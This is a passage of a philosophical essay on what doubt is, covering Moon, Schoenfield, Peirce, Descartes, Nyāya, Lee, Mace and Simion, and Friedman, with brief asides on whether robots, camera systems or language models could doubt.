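degree of doubt about *p* = the probability that the person believes not-*p* to have

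If the teacher starts to think there is a 2 percent chance that the clown is absent, her degree of doubt is 0.02. The credence account gives the same answer if her credence matches this belief. But Moon's formula uses her belief about a probability, so it gives no degree of doubt to someone who has no such belief. Moon also distinguishes the degree of a doubt from how strongly it is felt. A nervous flyer who believes a crash is extremely unlikely can have a tiny degree of doubt that she will land safely and still feel it intensely.

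### Awkward cases and a revision

An atheist who is certain that God does not exist presumably also believes it is possible that he does not. Moon's analysis then implies that she has some doubt that God exists, which sounds strange. Moon replies that it sounds strange only because speakers should make the strongest statement they can. It sounds right to say "she doesn't just doubt that God exists, she is certain that he doesn't", which suggests that she has both attitudes.

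The analysis has more trouble with unreflective disbelief. Suppose a woman glances into her refrigerator, sees that there is no hummus and moves on to other food. She has not formed the further belief that there might be no hummus. According to Moon's analysis, she has no doubt that there is hummus, even though she believes there isn't any. Moon admits that his intuition about such cases is weak, and he accepts what his theory implies about them. This seems to be a weakness of the analysis. On the credence account, she has a high degree of doubt, which fits the ordinary idea that doubting a claim is close to disbelieving it.

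Moon does accept that two other cases refute his first analysis. In one, some philosophers admit that an evil demon might be deceiving them into thinking they have hands, but say they do not have the slightest doubt about it. They can't take the possibility seriously. In the other, all the world's mathematicians agree that a theorem is true, and a woman who has not seen the proof says there is no doubt about it. Her husband points out that aliens might have infected the mathematicians with a virus that gives them only false beliefs about the theorem. She agrees that this is possible, but finds it too ridiculous to make her doubt the theorem at all.

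The revised analysis is:

A person has some doubt that *p* if and only if she believes that not-*p* is possible and does not believe that this possibility is insignificant.

An improbable possibility can still be significant. People who buy lottery tickets believe they will almost certainly lose, but keep their tickets because they do not dismiss the possibility of winning.

Moon considered requiring the doubter to believe that the possibility of being wrong is significant, but thought this would ask too much of a small child who doubts that her mother is home. The revised analysis requires only that the doubter not believe the possibility is insignificant. Oddly, this means that dismissing a possibility takes more sophistication than doubting. A child who believed that a demon might be deceiving her, but could not yet think of any possibility as insignificant, would automatically have some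 doubt that she has hands.

The revision could also be called circular, because people may judge that the woman finds the alien virus insignificant only because they have already judged that it gives her no doubt. Moon replies that a circular analysis can still be useful if it shows how doubt is connected with belief and possibility, an idea he takes from Peter Strawson. He also draws on work by Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath to offer an independent definition, on which the possibility of not-*p* is significant for a person if and only if it prevents her from knowing that *p*. Most epistemologists think that people can know they have hands even if a deceiving demon is possible, so that possibility is insignificant. Many philosophers deny that a lottery ticket holder can know in advance that she will lose, so on their view the chance of winning is significant. This definition avoids the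 circularity, but it makes the analysis depend on disputes about knowledge. A philosopher who thinks that knowledge requires ruling out every possible error will count even the possibility of a demon as significant.

A person can also fail to dismiss a possibility that she ought to dismiss. *What is reasonable doubt?* (Mace and Simion 2024) discusses a juror who refused to convict a girl because somebody might have planted a garment in her bag. He had no evidence of this, and not even the defense had suggested it. Moon's analysis, which explains what it is to have doubt, implies that he had some doubt about her guilt, since he believed this was possible and took the possibility seriously. Mace and Simion, who explain when a person should have doubt, call his doubt unreasonable. On their view, the mental capacities that produce doubt have the function of registering how easily a belief could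 be false, and a doubt is reasonable when such a capacity produces it while working properly.

Mace and Simion also disagree with Moon about the verb "doubt". Moon thinks it always marks a high degree of doubt, but they hold that even a tiny doubt about a claim makes "I doubt it" true. On their view, a doctor with a very small doubt about the safety of vaccines would speak truly if he told a patient he doubted they were safe, but he would mislead the patient into thinking his doubt was large enough to matter.

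### Dogs, bees and small children

The philosopher Seth Yalcin occasionally throws his dog, Fido, a bone at dinner. When Fido waits by his chair, Yalcin can naturally say that Fido thinks he might get a bone. But if "might" means that what one knows leaves something open, Fido would need a belief about his own knowledge for this to be true. Yalcin thinks this is too much to attribute to a dog. If he is right, defining doubt in terms of such a belief would also make doubt too sophisticated for Fido.

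Moon replies that a person can believe something without believing each part of a philosopher's analysis of it. Fred can believe that his friend knows the way home without knowing how Gettier's cases affect the definition of knowledge. Similarly, Fido can think that he might get a bone without thinking about what he knows. This is a good reply to the charge that Fido would need a theory of possibility. But he would still need to represent a bone as possible, in addition to wanting one and expecting one to some degree. His waiting by the chair does not show that he represents this possibility.

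Moon thinks his account has the advantage of implying that very simple creatures don't doubt. Peter Carruthers has argued that bees have simple beliefs that guide their behavior. Even if he is right, Moon finds it wrong to say that a bee doubts anything as it flies around, and his account explains this by requiring a belief about what is possible. However, other theories could explain the same intuition. Someone might deny that bees doubt because she thinks doubt has to be felt, or because she thinks bees have no beliefs at all. In a later paper, Moon is skeptical that bees have beliefs.

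His account allows more complex animals and small children to doubt. If a chimpanzee approaches another creature tentatively because she believes that it might not be a friend, she has doubt that it is a friend. A child can doubt as soon as she can think that her mother might not be home, though she may be unable to think that this is likely or unlikely. Moon accepts that such a child would have doubt without any degree of doubt. A referee objected that a child can be more or less hesitant, anxious or curious, and that her doubt should therefore come in degrees too. Moon answers that these signs can have other causes. A child may be very unwilling to say that her mother is home because she dislikes making statements. (Experiments with animals and children try to separate explanations of this kind.)

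### If "might" only expresses a credence

Yalcin instead takes the sentence about Fido to mean only that Fido has some credence above 0 that he will get a bone. On this view, which is part of a wider theory called credal expressivism, "might" does not contribute to the content of Fido's thought. In an example from Yalcin's *Epistemic Modals* (2007), Cleopatra says that Antony's fleet probably outnumbers the enemy's. Descriptivism, the traditional view, holds that she is describing what her evidence supports, while credal expressivism holds that she is expressing a high credence that Antony's fleet outnumbers the enemy's.

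The theory has an awkward implication for Moon:

believing that not-*p* is possible = having a credence above 0 in not-*p*

Moon's first analysis would then give the same result as the credence account for anyone whose credences in *p* and not-*p* add up to 1. If the teacher has a credence of 0.98 that the clown is there and 0.02 that he is absent, she believes that he might be absent, so she has some doubt.

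Moon answers in a footnote that the teacher may have an attitude toward the claim that the clown is there without having formed any credence in the claim that he isn't. She would begin to doubt when she formed that second credence. This separates the two accounts only slightly, because doubt would add just a second number, which anyone who knew the first could work out by subtraction. Many probabilists would also say that giving one answer a probability of 0.98 already gives the others a total of 0.02.

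The revised analysis would still differ from the credence account when a person dismisses a possibility as insignificant. But the teacher has not dismissed the possibility that the clown is absent, so the revision does not help with her case.

Moon, in *A New Puzzle About Belief and Credence*, gives reasons to resist credal expressivism. Someone who wakes up thirsty at night and stumbles around the cat believes that the cat is there. She does not seem to believe that the cat is probably there, or that it is definitely there. A deer that sees some alfalfa and calmly walks over to eat it seems to believe that there is food, without any belief about how probable food is. These cases conflict with credal expressivism if every belief comes with a credence, because the deer's credence would then be a belief about probability. Something has to be given up:

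| What a philosopher gives up | Does the deer have a credence that there is food? | Does it have a belief about how probable food is? |
|---|---|---|
| Having a credence is the same as having a belief about probability | Yes | No |
| A creature can believe something without any belief about how probable it is | Yes | Yes |
| Every belief comes with a credence | No | No |

Moon says he is agnostic between credal expressivism and descriptivism, but he finds it most plausible that the deer has a belief and no credence.

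That option could weaken his original argument. The teacher's unreflective belief is much like that of the person who stumbles around the cat. If neither has a credence, a credence theorist can say that doubt is a credence below 1, and that the teacher has no doubt because she has no credence. Moon would then need another reason to prefer his own account. He could insist that the teacher, unlike the deer, already had some degree of confidence, since it could rise when she called the roll. But it is hard to see why she would have one if the thirsty person has none.

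There may also be an attitude of allowing for something, which is neither a credence nor a belief about possibility. In *Slovenian 'Dopuščati' and the Semantics of Epistemic Modals*, Močnik analyzes a Slovenian verb that means "to allow for the possibility that". On a standard model of such an attitude, a person allows for a claim if it is true in at least one scenario that her beliefs leave open. This model would not serve Moon's purposes. Moon thinks that belief is compatible with a little doubt, but on this model someone who believes that it will rain cannot also allow for its staying dry, because her beliefs leave open only scenarios in which it rains. The model also implies that a person who has never considered actualism allows for its being false, simply because none of her beliefs rule it out.

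### Setting a belief aside

Someone who believes she might be wrong still has to decide what to do about it. Schoenfield focuses on what happens next, and admits that her use of "doubting" departs somewhat from ordinary usage. In her example, a woman on her way to work hears a fictional story about a house that burned down and starts to worry that she left her stove on. The story is no evidence about her stove. She sets aside her belief that the stove is off, along with closely related beliefs, such as that there are no open flames in her kitchen. Then she remembers that she cleaned the stove just before leaving and would have noticed if it had been on. She concludes that it is off and carries on with her day.

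Schoenfield describes the woman as looking at the question from a perspective of doubt. Schoenfield uses "perspective" to mean a set of beliefs, credences and rules of reasoning that aim at truth. A perspective of doubt has fewer commitments than a person's usual one, and there are indefinitely many such perspectives. The woman can recover her belief from the one she adopts, but she might not have been able to if she had also set aside her memories of that morning.

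Sometimes a belief cannot be recovered without the reasoning that is in doubt. A detective has two suspects and begins with a credence of 0.5 in the guilt of each. After working all night, he concludes, correctly and from good evidence, that the thief was Lucy. His partner, whom he trusts, tells him that his late-night reasoning is no better than chance. If he sets that reasoning aside, he has no support for his conclusion and is back at 0.5. Many philosophers think he should adopt that credence, and Roush's equation for correcting one's confidence would give the same result. But if people set aside all reasoning from past experience to the future, they can't recover their belief that the sun will rise tomorrow either, and few think they should give up that belief.

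To separate these cases, David Christensen and Katia Vavova have proposed that a person should give up a belief when, after setting aside the reasoning in doubt, she still has good reasons to think the belief is mistaken, and not merely because she lacks reasons in its favor. The detective still has a good reason to think he made a mistake, because his record late at night is poor. Someone who sets aside all reasoning from experience has no reason to think she is right about the sunrise, but also none to think she is wrong.

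Schoenfield argues that this principle cannot help someone who is deciding what to believe and aims only at the truth. The detective has to decide from some perspective. If he can still use his reasoning about the evidence, he will conclude that Lucy is the thief, and therefore that he got lucky this time and should keep his belief. If he can't use it, he is already in the perspective of doubt, from which he should be at 0.5. In both this case and the sunrise case, the answer depends on the starting perspective, so one cannot choose between the two perspectives by deliberating.

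He cannot decide from a neutral perspective, Schoenfield argues, because any set of commitments either permits him to use the reasoning or does not. If it is indeterminate which kind he has, then it is also indeterminate what he should conclude, and this favors neither answer. He also cannot settle the question by pointing out that Christensen and Vavova's principle sounds right. It seems right that a person with an undefeated reason to think she is mistaken should think so, but a reason can be undefeated from a less informed perspective and defeated from her own. Nobody thinks she should give up a belief whenever a less informed neighbor would have good reason to think it mistaken.

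Her argument does not apply to philosophers who think the detective should keep his belief, or to skeptics who would also give up the belief about the sunrise. She also allows that there may be a fact about what is rational that the detective cannot discover by deliberating in this way.

The detective could try to avoid the problem by deciding in the afternoon, before he has looked at the evidence, to distrust any conclusions he reaches after a sleepless night. He can see then that he would be right more often if he followed this rule, so if he aims at the truth, he has a reason to adopt it. But the problem returns at three in the morning, when his evidence seems to show that this night is an exception.

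Schoenfield makes a similar point about designing a robot to explore Mars. If its designer expects some of its calculations to be no better than chance when its battery is low, she will want it to discard them then and return to its earlier probabilities. She will not want it to discard its beliefs about Earth just because it can't recover them after setting them aside. The robot's habits of doubt would reflect her confidence in its different abilities, and it could not justify those habits by its own reasoning. Schoenfield speculates that evolution may have given people their habits in a similar way, making them sensitive to errors their ancestors were prone to make.

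### A machine that represents possible error

The Mars robot could follow its battery rule without doubting anything in Moon's sense. A program can restore an earlier probability whenever a voltage falls below some level, without ever representing that its calculation might be wrong. The robot would come closer to doubting in Schoenfield's sense if it set some of its commitments aside and examined what the rest supported.

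On Moon's account, a probability below 1 is not enough for doubt either. Suppose a school's camera system assigns a probability of 0.98 to the class clown being in the room. Even if this number works as a credence, the system has no more doubt than the teacher did when she walked in. To doubt, it would also need a state that represents his absence as possible. That state should depend on the system's information, so that it might appear after a report of a twin brother and disappear once someone confirmed the boy's identity.

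Moon's revised analysis makes doubt easy for some machines. If the camera system represented every pupil in the school as a possible match, and could not treat any possibility as insignificant, it would have some doubt about every identification. And if credal expressivism is true, the system may need only a credence of 0.02 that the clown is absent in order to doubt, which it could get by subtracting 0.98 from 1.

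A language model can also write "I might be wrong about that." Moon holds that when a speaker can competently say this, the sentence expresses a belief that not-*p* is possible. But the phrase is common in the human writing that language models learn from, so a model might produce it without any state that represents a particular answer as possibly mistaken.

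## Doubt as a state that halts action and starts inquiry

A woman on her way to work who thinks she might have left the stove on will usually stop and go back to check. Some philosophers think her state counts as doubt because it has effects like these, whatever her credences are.

### Peirce on belief and doubt

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), held that doubt and belief differ in how they feel and in their effects. Belief guides action. Peirce's example is the Assassins, who rushed to their deaths at their leader's command because they believed obedience would bring them everlasting happiness. Had they doubted this, they would not have done it. Belief is also a calm state that people want to keep, while doubt is an uneasy one they struggle to escape.

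Peirce uses "inquiry" to mean the struggle that begins with doubt and ends when belief returns. He compares doubt to the irritation of a nerve, which sets off a reflex, and belief to the association that makes a person's mouth water at the smell of a peach. A belief may cause no action for years, but it prepares the believer to act in a certain way when the occasion comes.

In *What Pragmatism Is* (1905), Peirce describes belief as a habit of mind, mostly unconscious, that lasts until some surprise starts to break it up, and doubt as the lack of such a habit. Moon's teacher fits this description. When she walks into the classroom, she is ready to treat the boy in front of her as the class clown. When he says that he is the clown's twin, she no longer has a settled way of treating him, and she may put down the register and ask him questions. Before he spoke, she could have been more confident,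 but she had no doubt because nothing had disturbed her habit.

Peirce also considers someone who has no doubt about scores of things but can't believe she is right about all of them. On the credence account, which treats doubt as less than full confidence, she presumably has a little doubt about each. Peirce replies that doubt has a threshold and arises only from a definite stimulus. Admitting that she must be wrong somewhere does not disturb any particular habit. He writes in an 1893 revision of *The Fixation of Belief* that our mistaken opinions remain our opinions until we can identify them.

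Peirce concludes that the only aim of inquiry is to settle opinion. A firm belief satisfies people completely whether or not it is true, even if they think they want a true one. They could therefore try to settle opinion by picking an answer and avoiding anything that might upset it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce thinks this method fails in practice because people live among others who disagree with them, and it eventually occurs to them that those opinions may be as good as their own.

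Peirce's conclusion about the aim of inquiry seems too strong. A pill that made the woman certain her stove was off would end her doubt, but she would probably still prefer to go home and look. Peirce explains why people stop inquiring once they are convinced, but this does not show that being convinced was all they wanted. However, his account of doubt needs only the weaker claim that doubt tends to start inquiry and that inquiry tends to stop when doubt does.

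### Descartes's deliberate doubt

Peirce was partly arguing against René Descartes, who used doubt as a deliberate method in his *Meditations* (1641). The method has several steps:

1. Descartes resolves to withhold assent from anything he has some reason to doubt, as firmly as he would from an obvious falsehood. He has too many beliefs to examine singly, so he examines their sources.
2. His senses have sometimes deceived him about small or distant things. This alone gives him little reason to doubt that he is sitting by a fire.
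3. He has dreamed of sitting by the fire while he was in bed, and he knows of no sure sign that he is awake now. He can therefore doubt that the fire is there, but two and three still make five, even in a dream.
4. A sufficiently powerful being could make him go wrong even when he adds two and three.
5. His old opinions keep coming back out of habit, so he pretends that a malicious demon is deceiving him about everything it can.
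6. Even a demon could not deceive him about his own existence, since he has to exist in order to doubt. From here he argues that a perfect God exists and is no deceiver, and that whatever he clearly and distinctly perceives is therefore true.

Descartes used doubt to seek a secure foundation for knowledge. He compared himself to a man who fears that some of the apples in his basket are rotten, and who tips them all out so that he can put back only the sound ones.

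In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), Peirce argues that nobody can follow Descartes's rule and begin by doubting everything, because people have to start with the beliefs they actually have. It never occurs to them to question many of these beliefs, and adopting a rule does not remove them. The Cartesian therefore only pretends to doubt them, and won't be satisfied until he has formally recovered them all. Peirce compares this to traveling to Constantinople by way of the North Pole. A person may later find a positive reason to doubt something she used to believe, but then she doubts it for that reason and not because of Descartes's rule.

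For Peirce, an inquiry starts only with "a real and living doubt", and writing a question down is not enough. Inquiry can begin from any premises that nobody actually doubts, so it does not need the kind of foundation Descartes wanted. The 1893 revision adds that doubts about these premises may arise later.

Descartes would have agreed with some of this. He introduced the demon because he noticed that resolving to doubt was not enough to dislodge his habits. He also said his project concerned knowledge, not action, so he never claimed that it should stop him from warming his hands at the fire. Peirce allows that a general review of where our beliefs came from can awaken real doubts, because we took most of them on trust when we were too young to judge. A deliberate exercise can therefore cause real doubt even if the exercise itself is not doubt. They still disagree about what doubt is for.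 Descartes uses it to test all his beliefs at once, while Peirce thinks its purpose is to move a person from a belief that has failed to one that works.

### What doubt depends on

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in the notes published as *On Certainty*, argued that doubt needs grounds and that doubting anything presupposes that some things are not in doubt. He compared these fixed points to the hinges on which a door turns. The woman who goes back to check her stove takes it for granted that her house still exists and that she can see whether a burner is lit. If she doubted those things too, looking at the stove would not resolve her doubt about it.

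Wittgenstein was responding to G. E. Moore, who claimed to know, for example, that the earth had existed for many years before he was born. Lemos's *Two Criticisms of the Commonsense Tradition* quotes a passage in which Wittgenstein denies that Moore knows such things. Wittgenstein says that they stand fast for both him and Moore, and that treating them as solid is part of how people doubt and inquire. Lemos also describes a related criticism of Moore, on which such things can be neither rationally believed nor rationally doubted. That criticism goes further than Peirce, who says that people do not in fact doubt these things and cannot start by pretending to.

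The idea that doubt requires grounds is more plausible for reasonable doubt than for doubt in general. As Schoenfield points out, people sometimes doubt for no apparent reason. Such a doubt has a cause, perhaps tiredness or a frightening story, rather than grounds, but it can still make someone go home to check the stove.

Philosophers of the Nyāya school in India made a careful study of what causes doubt, which they called *saṃśaya*. According to Sathish (2026), in *Pramana*, inquiry in Nyāya begins only when there is genuine doubt. The *Nyāya-sūtra*, the school's founding text, describes doubt as a wavering judgment about a thing, made by someone who is looking for a feature that would settle what it is. The text lists five sources of doubt, which the school's commentators traditionally explain with examples like these:

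| Source of doubt | Example |
|---|---|
| A property shared by several kinds of thing | A tall shape at dusk could be a post or a person. |
| A property unique to the thing in question | Only sounds are audible, so audibility does not help to show whether sound is eternal. |
| Conflicting claims | One philosopher says that there is a self and another denies it. |
| Perception that is not always reliable | People seem to see water in a pool, but also in a mirage. |
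| Failure to perceive that is not always reliable | People see no water where there is none, but also where it is underground. |

Later commentators disagreed about whether unreliable perception and unreliable failure to perceive are separate kinds. The list is still more informative than Peirce's remark that a surprise disturbs a habit. It also explains why doubt leads to one inquiry rather than another. The teacher's doubt comes from features the clown would share with a twin, so she needs to find one they do not share, such as a scar or a memory of last week's lesson.

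### Lee's functional account

Lee's later paper, *On Doubt* (2018), develops a commonsense functionalist account of doubting that something is so. A commonsense functionalist starts with what most people take for granted about a state's causes and effects. For example, injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to make people wince and want it to stop. David Lewis, whom Lee cites, showed how to turn such truisms into a definition. One joins them into a single sentence, replaces the word "pain" with "some state", and defines pain as the state that makes the sentence true.

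A simple functionalist account of doubt could start with causes like those in the Nyāya list. Conflicting reports or signs of error about a claim would tend to cause doubt, which would then tend to make a person reluctant to assert the claim or act on it, and more willing to look for evidence. Lee specifies a role for doubt, adds two refinements, and thinks that even philosophers who reject functionalism can accept much of the result.

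The phrase "tend to" matters because a disposition can exist without showing itself. Michael Fara, in work that Lee cites, points out that wood is disposed to burn when heated but won't burn in a vacuum chamber. Similarly, a soldier who doubts that a bridge is safe may march across it without hesitating because an officer has ordered him to, even though his doubt would normally have stopped him. Lee also cites David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, who argue that dispositions come in degrees, as doubt seems to.

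Lee uses his account to address how doubt relates to belief. If both are sets of dispositions, they could conflict but also overlap. A driver may rely on her brakes every day but have them inspected before a trip through the mountains. She has most of the dispositions of someone who believes that they work and a few of someone who doubts it. If a person can believe something without having every relevant disposition, her belief can survive a little doubt but not a great deal of it.

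In other cases, neither word fits well. Eric Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but often act as if they thought otherwise. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't. We should expect similar borderline cases under a functional account of doubt.

Lee also asks whether doubt could be the same as suspended judgment. The philosopher Guilielmo notes that most authors treat the two as different attitudes but say little about how they are related, and names Lee and Moon as exceptions. The usual division of attitudes into belief, disbelief and suspended judgment leaves doubt out.

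Someone who doubts that ghosts haunt a house leans towards thinking they don't, so this kind of doubt has a different functional role from suspending judgment. Someone who is in doubt about whether ghosts haunt it leans neither way, but this state can still have different effects from suspended judgment. A person who has decided that nobody will ever know whether there are ghosts may suspend judgment calmly for the rest of her life, without the restlessness that Peirce attributes to doubt.

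### What doubt is for

Doubt cannot usefully send people to check everything, because there are too many ways to be wrong. Christopher Hookway, a scholar of Peirce, treats doubt as a felt state that regulates inquiry. A feeling of unease can direct someone's attention to one possible mistake without her having to reason about all the others. (Whether doubt has to be felt is a separate dispute.)

Such a feeling helps only if it responds to the right things. Mace and Simion base their account of good doubt on its biological function. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors, which partly explains why people still have hearts. They think that, in the same sense, the cognitive system's function is to produce knowledge, and that doubt supports it by keeping out beliefs that could easily be false. They borrow Timothy Williamson's comparison with an immune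 system. Doubt too can be overactive, as it is in a skeptic who doubts that she has hands.

Mace and Simion distinguish reasonable doubt from accurate doubt, which they define as follows:

A person's degree of doubt about *p* is accurate if and only if it matches the risk of error involved in believing *p*.

On this account, a doubt is accurate if it matches the risk that the belief is false, meaning how easily the belief could have been false if the person had formed it in the same way. A doubt is reasonable if the capacity that produced it was working properly. In a well-known philosophical example, Barney is driving through a county full of fake barns and happens to look at a real one. His belief that it is a barn is true, but he could easily have been looking at a fake, so a high degree of doubt would be accurate. It would not be reasonable, because Barney has no idea that there are fakes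 in the area and his doubt would match the risk only by luck.

Doubt can also be reasonable without being accurate. Mace and Simion think that doubting the safety of vaccines is often, but not always, unreasonable. Some doubters encounter so much misleading information that their evidence suggests a real risk of error. Their capacity to doubt may be working as it should.

Their account also applies to a juror who doubts a defendant's guilt only because he is secretly biased in the defendant's favor. Ernest Sosa has proposed that suspending judgment on a question is proper if one does it because one lacks the competence to answer. Mace and Simion argue that this proposal wrongly excuses the juror's doubt, because his bias is what makes him incompetent. On their account, his doubt is unreasonable because a properly working capacity would have responded to the strong evidence of guilt.

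Mace and Simion's measure of risk has odd results. Only a few balls would have to fall differently for a losing lottery ticket to win, so the belief that the ticket will lose could easily have been false. High doubt about that belief would then be accurate, even if the ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning. On the credence account, the doubt would only be as high as that chance. Mace and Simion allow readers to substitute another theory of risk, and one based on probability would avoid the problem.

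Arithmetic creates a different difficulty if risk depends on how easily the claim itself could have been false. Because 25 × 90 must equal 2,250, someone who is terrible at multiplication and guesses the right answer would run no risk, and any doubt she had would be inaccurate. It would be better to ask how easily her method could have given her a wrong answer. This fits what Mace and Simion say about Barney, whose way of identifying barns would often mislead him in that county.

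### Idle doubt and other reasons to hesitate

Some doubts have no visible effect. Mace and Simion describe a woman with a poor memory who wonders whether she has misremembered which of two brothers, Phil and Grant Mitchell, is older. Her doubt may be reasonable, but so little depends on the answer that they think she should not dwell on it. If she doesn't look it up and soon thinks about something else, her doubt has not stopped her from doing anything or started an inquiry.

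A functionalist can say that the woman would have hesitated if a large quiz prize had depended on her answer. Peirce allows for this in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), where he says that a habit depends on how it would lead someone to act in any possible circumstances, however improbable. The same test separates idle doubt from Descartes's exercise. A large prize would make the woman more careful about the brothers, but if Descartes got cold, he would move closer to the fire without first checking whether it was there.

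Peirce gives the example of waiting at a railway station and, out of boredom, comparing the advantages of trains he never expects to take. He calls this feigned hesitancy and says it plays a great part in scientific inquiry. In the 1893 revision, he claims that doubt is usually either feigned hesitancy or hesitancy about some future action, and that settling an imaginary dilemma helps form a habit that will work in a real emergency.

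Peirce's feigned hesitancy differs from the pretended doubt he attacks in Descartes, so the fact that it can produce real habits does not show that Descartes's doubts could too. Peirce pretends only that he needs to travel. He really does not know which train is best, and finding out would change which one he took if he ever had to go. Descartes already had a settled way of behaving around fires and expected to keep it.

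People can also doubt a claim when inquiry is impossible. A historian can doubt that Julius Caesar ate breakfast on the day he died, while knowing that no surviving record could settle it. She won't look for evidence, but she won't state in a lecture that he ate breakfast or base an argument on it either. Being unwilling to rely on a claim therefore seems more central to doubt than trying to find out whether it is true.

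Other cases involve hesitation without doubt. Peirce reaches into his purse on a horse-drawn streetcar, finds a five-cent nickel and five one-cent coins, and hesitates for a moment over which to use. He calls this doubt, though he admits the word is out of proportion to the occasion. But he knows that either choice will pay the fare, so he only has to decide between them and need not doubt any claim about the coins or the fare.

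High stakes can make people check things they do not doubt. In an example from Mace and Simion, someone has to enter the product of 25 and 90 to defuse a bomb. She is good at mental arithmetic and has correctly worked out the answer, 2,250. They say that doubting this answer would be unreasonable given her evidence, but that entertaining the doubt and using a calculator may still be best, all things considered. She could also use the calculator without doubting her answer, as an experienced pilot goes through a checklist before every flight.

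Anxiety can also halt action. A parachutist may freeze at the door of the plane even though she has no doubt that her parachute will open. In *Function-first approach to doubt*, Mace observes that people are sometimes willing to be guided by their doubts but see no such value in anxiety. In many countries, a juror has a reason not to convict if she has a reasonable doubt about the defendant's guilt, but not if she is merely anxious about speaking in front of the other jurors.

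One way to distinguish these causes is to change only the evidence. Watching an expert inspect her parachute should make the parachutist more willing to jump if she doubts that it was packed properly, but it may not help if she is afraid of heights. Showing Peirce that the streetcar accepts both kinds of coin will not help him choose between them. The test is imperfect, since reassurance can calm an anxious person and some people keep doubting whatever the evidence is. But hesitation that responds to evidence about a particular claim, in several situations, is much better evidence of doubt than a single pause.

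### The role a machine's state would need

A machine can pause for reasons other than doubt. A school's camera system, for example, may take longer than usual to identify a pupil because its processor is overloaded. Even a rule that made the system pause whenever its probability for an identification fell below 0.9 would do only a small part of what doubt does.

To play more of the role of doubt, the system would need a state that responds to evidence about whether the boy in the room is the class clown. A report that the clown has a twin brother might cause this state, even if the image was clear. The state would then have to affect everything the system does with the identification. If the system displayed the word "uncertain" but still marked the clown present and messaged his parents, it would be no closer to doubting than someone who writes down a question. It would come closer if it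 left the register blank, held back the message, and looked for a feature that could tell the brothers apart. Once it found one, it should rely on an identification again.

The same standard applies to language models that write about their doubts. Sathish trained two models to solve logic problems in a format based on Nyāya, in which the first step is to state what kind of doubt the problem raises. The larger model answered all ten test problems correctly, though only four of its ten responses followed the format strictly. A model may write the doubt step only because its training examples contained one. A researcher could test whether the step affects the rest of the answer by replacing the doubt the model wrote with a different one.

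## Doubt as an attitude toward an open question

A woman who goes home to check her stove wants to know whether it is on. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, argues that some states of mind are directed at questions like this, just as beliefs are directed at claims. Her main example is suspended judgment, the neutral stance of someone who has considered a question without settling it. If being in doubt is the same as suspending judgment, her account is also a theory of doubt.

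### Why a question

Someone who suspends judgment about whether there are ghosts neither believes nor disbelieves in them, but suspending judgment must involve more than that because, as Ralph Wedgwood remarks, even rocks and numbers have no beliefs either way. Having also considered the question isn't enough, since a person might start thinking about ghosts, get bored and think about lunch instead. Friedman therefore argues in *Suspended judgment* that suspension is, or at least involves, an attitude of its own. She describes someone with neither a belief nor this attitude as being in the null state.

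Part of her case for questions rests on grammar. "Sam believes that snow is white" is good English, but "Sam suspends judgment that snow is white" is not. People suspend judgment about whether snow is white, or about who is coming to a party, and words like "whether" and "who" introduce questions.

Friedman admits that the grammar is not decisive. Someone could reply that suspending judgment about a question just means having some attitude toward each of its possible answers. Her counterexample is the question of what the Earth's core is made of. The possible answers include sulfur, nickel and bubble gum, and a person who has never heard of sulfur can't have an attitude toward the claim that the core is made of it. That person can still suspend judgment about the question, because doing so only requires understanding it.

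Suspending judgment on a question takes more than understanding it. A student who knows that the lecture starts at noon can still understand the question "What time does the lecture start?", but it would be strange for her to wonder what time it starts. Friedman thinks suspended judgment resembles wondering in this respect. More controversially, she thinks it also includes some interest in the answer.

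In *Why Suspend Judging?*, Friedman (2017) claims that a person suspends judgment about a question if and only if she is inquiring into it. By "inquiring" Friedman means a state of mind that requires no activity. A detective and a trash collector may pick up the same items at a crime scene, but only the detective's "research agenda", as Friedman calls it, includes the question of who committed the crime.

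If wondering involves suspending judgment, that would explain why "Bob went to the party, but I wonder whether he went" sounds so bad. The speaker both believes that Bob went and suspends judgment about it, which is much like having contradictory beliefs. People do get into such states. A woman may spend twenty minutes wondering where her keys are when she knows, but can't momentarily recall, that she put them in her tennis bag. Friedman thinks this is possible, but that something has gone wrong when it happens.

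Friedman's theory gives a simple explanation of why Moon's teacher has no doubt at first. The question of whether the class clown is there is not open for her until he claims to be his own twin. But suppose she then still believes he is the clown, though with a little doubt. Moon thinks this can be perfectly reasonable, whereas on Friedman's view, someone who believes an answer while the question is open for them has conflicting attitudes. The theory therefore fits being in doubt about whether something is true better than it fits having a little doubt.

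### A lottery ticket and a fair coin

A more familiar way to represent neutrality is as a credence near 0.5. Raleigh rejects this in *Suspending is Believing*, even though he disagrees with Friedman about most other things. He points out that someone with a lottery ticket may be almost certain it will lose and still reasonably suspend judgment about whether it will win.

Raleigh also reports Friedman's argument about combining claims. Suppose a woman knows nothing about ten strangers and, for each one, has a credence of 0.5 that the stranger owns a bicycle. If she treats the ten claims as independent, her credence that all ten own one is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Friedman thinks a person who suspends judgment about each of several claims can sometimes also suspend judgment about whether they are all true. If so, suspending judgment is compatible with a credence far below 0.5.

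Supporters of the Threshold View, on which belief is a high degree of confidence, can reply that these people are not neutral, because one believes that her ticket will lose and the other believes that some of the strangers have no bicycle. This seems right about the strangers but less convincing about the ticket, which its owner will probably keep until she has checked the numbers. Scott Sturgeon argues more simply, and Raleigh agrees, that someone can suspend judgment about a claim without assigning it any particular probability.

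It is harder to show that a middling credence is not sufficient for suspending judgment. Suppose a referee tosses a coin to decide which team kicks off, and one captain calls heads. Both know that the coin is fair, so both have a credence of 0.5 in heads. The captain wonders how it will land. The referee only wants a fair way to choose and has no interest in the result. On Friedman's account the captain suspends judgment and the referee does not, so suspension can't simply be the credence they share.

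A critic could answer that the referee suspends judgment too, since she would readily say she has no idea how the coin will land. Raleigh leaves open whether a credence of about 0.5 is one way of suspending judgment. The coin example is therefore weak evidence against the credence account, because it persuades only those who already think that suspension requires more than a middling credence. The better objection is that people can be neutral without a middling credence.

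### Maria and the planets

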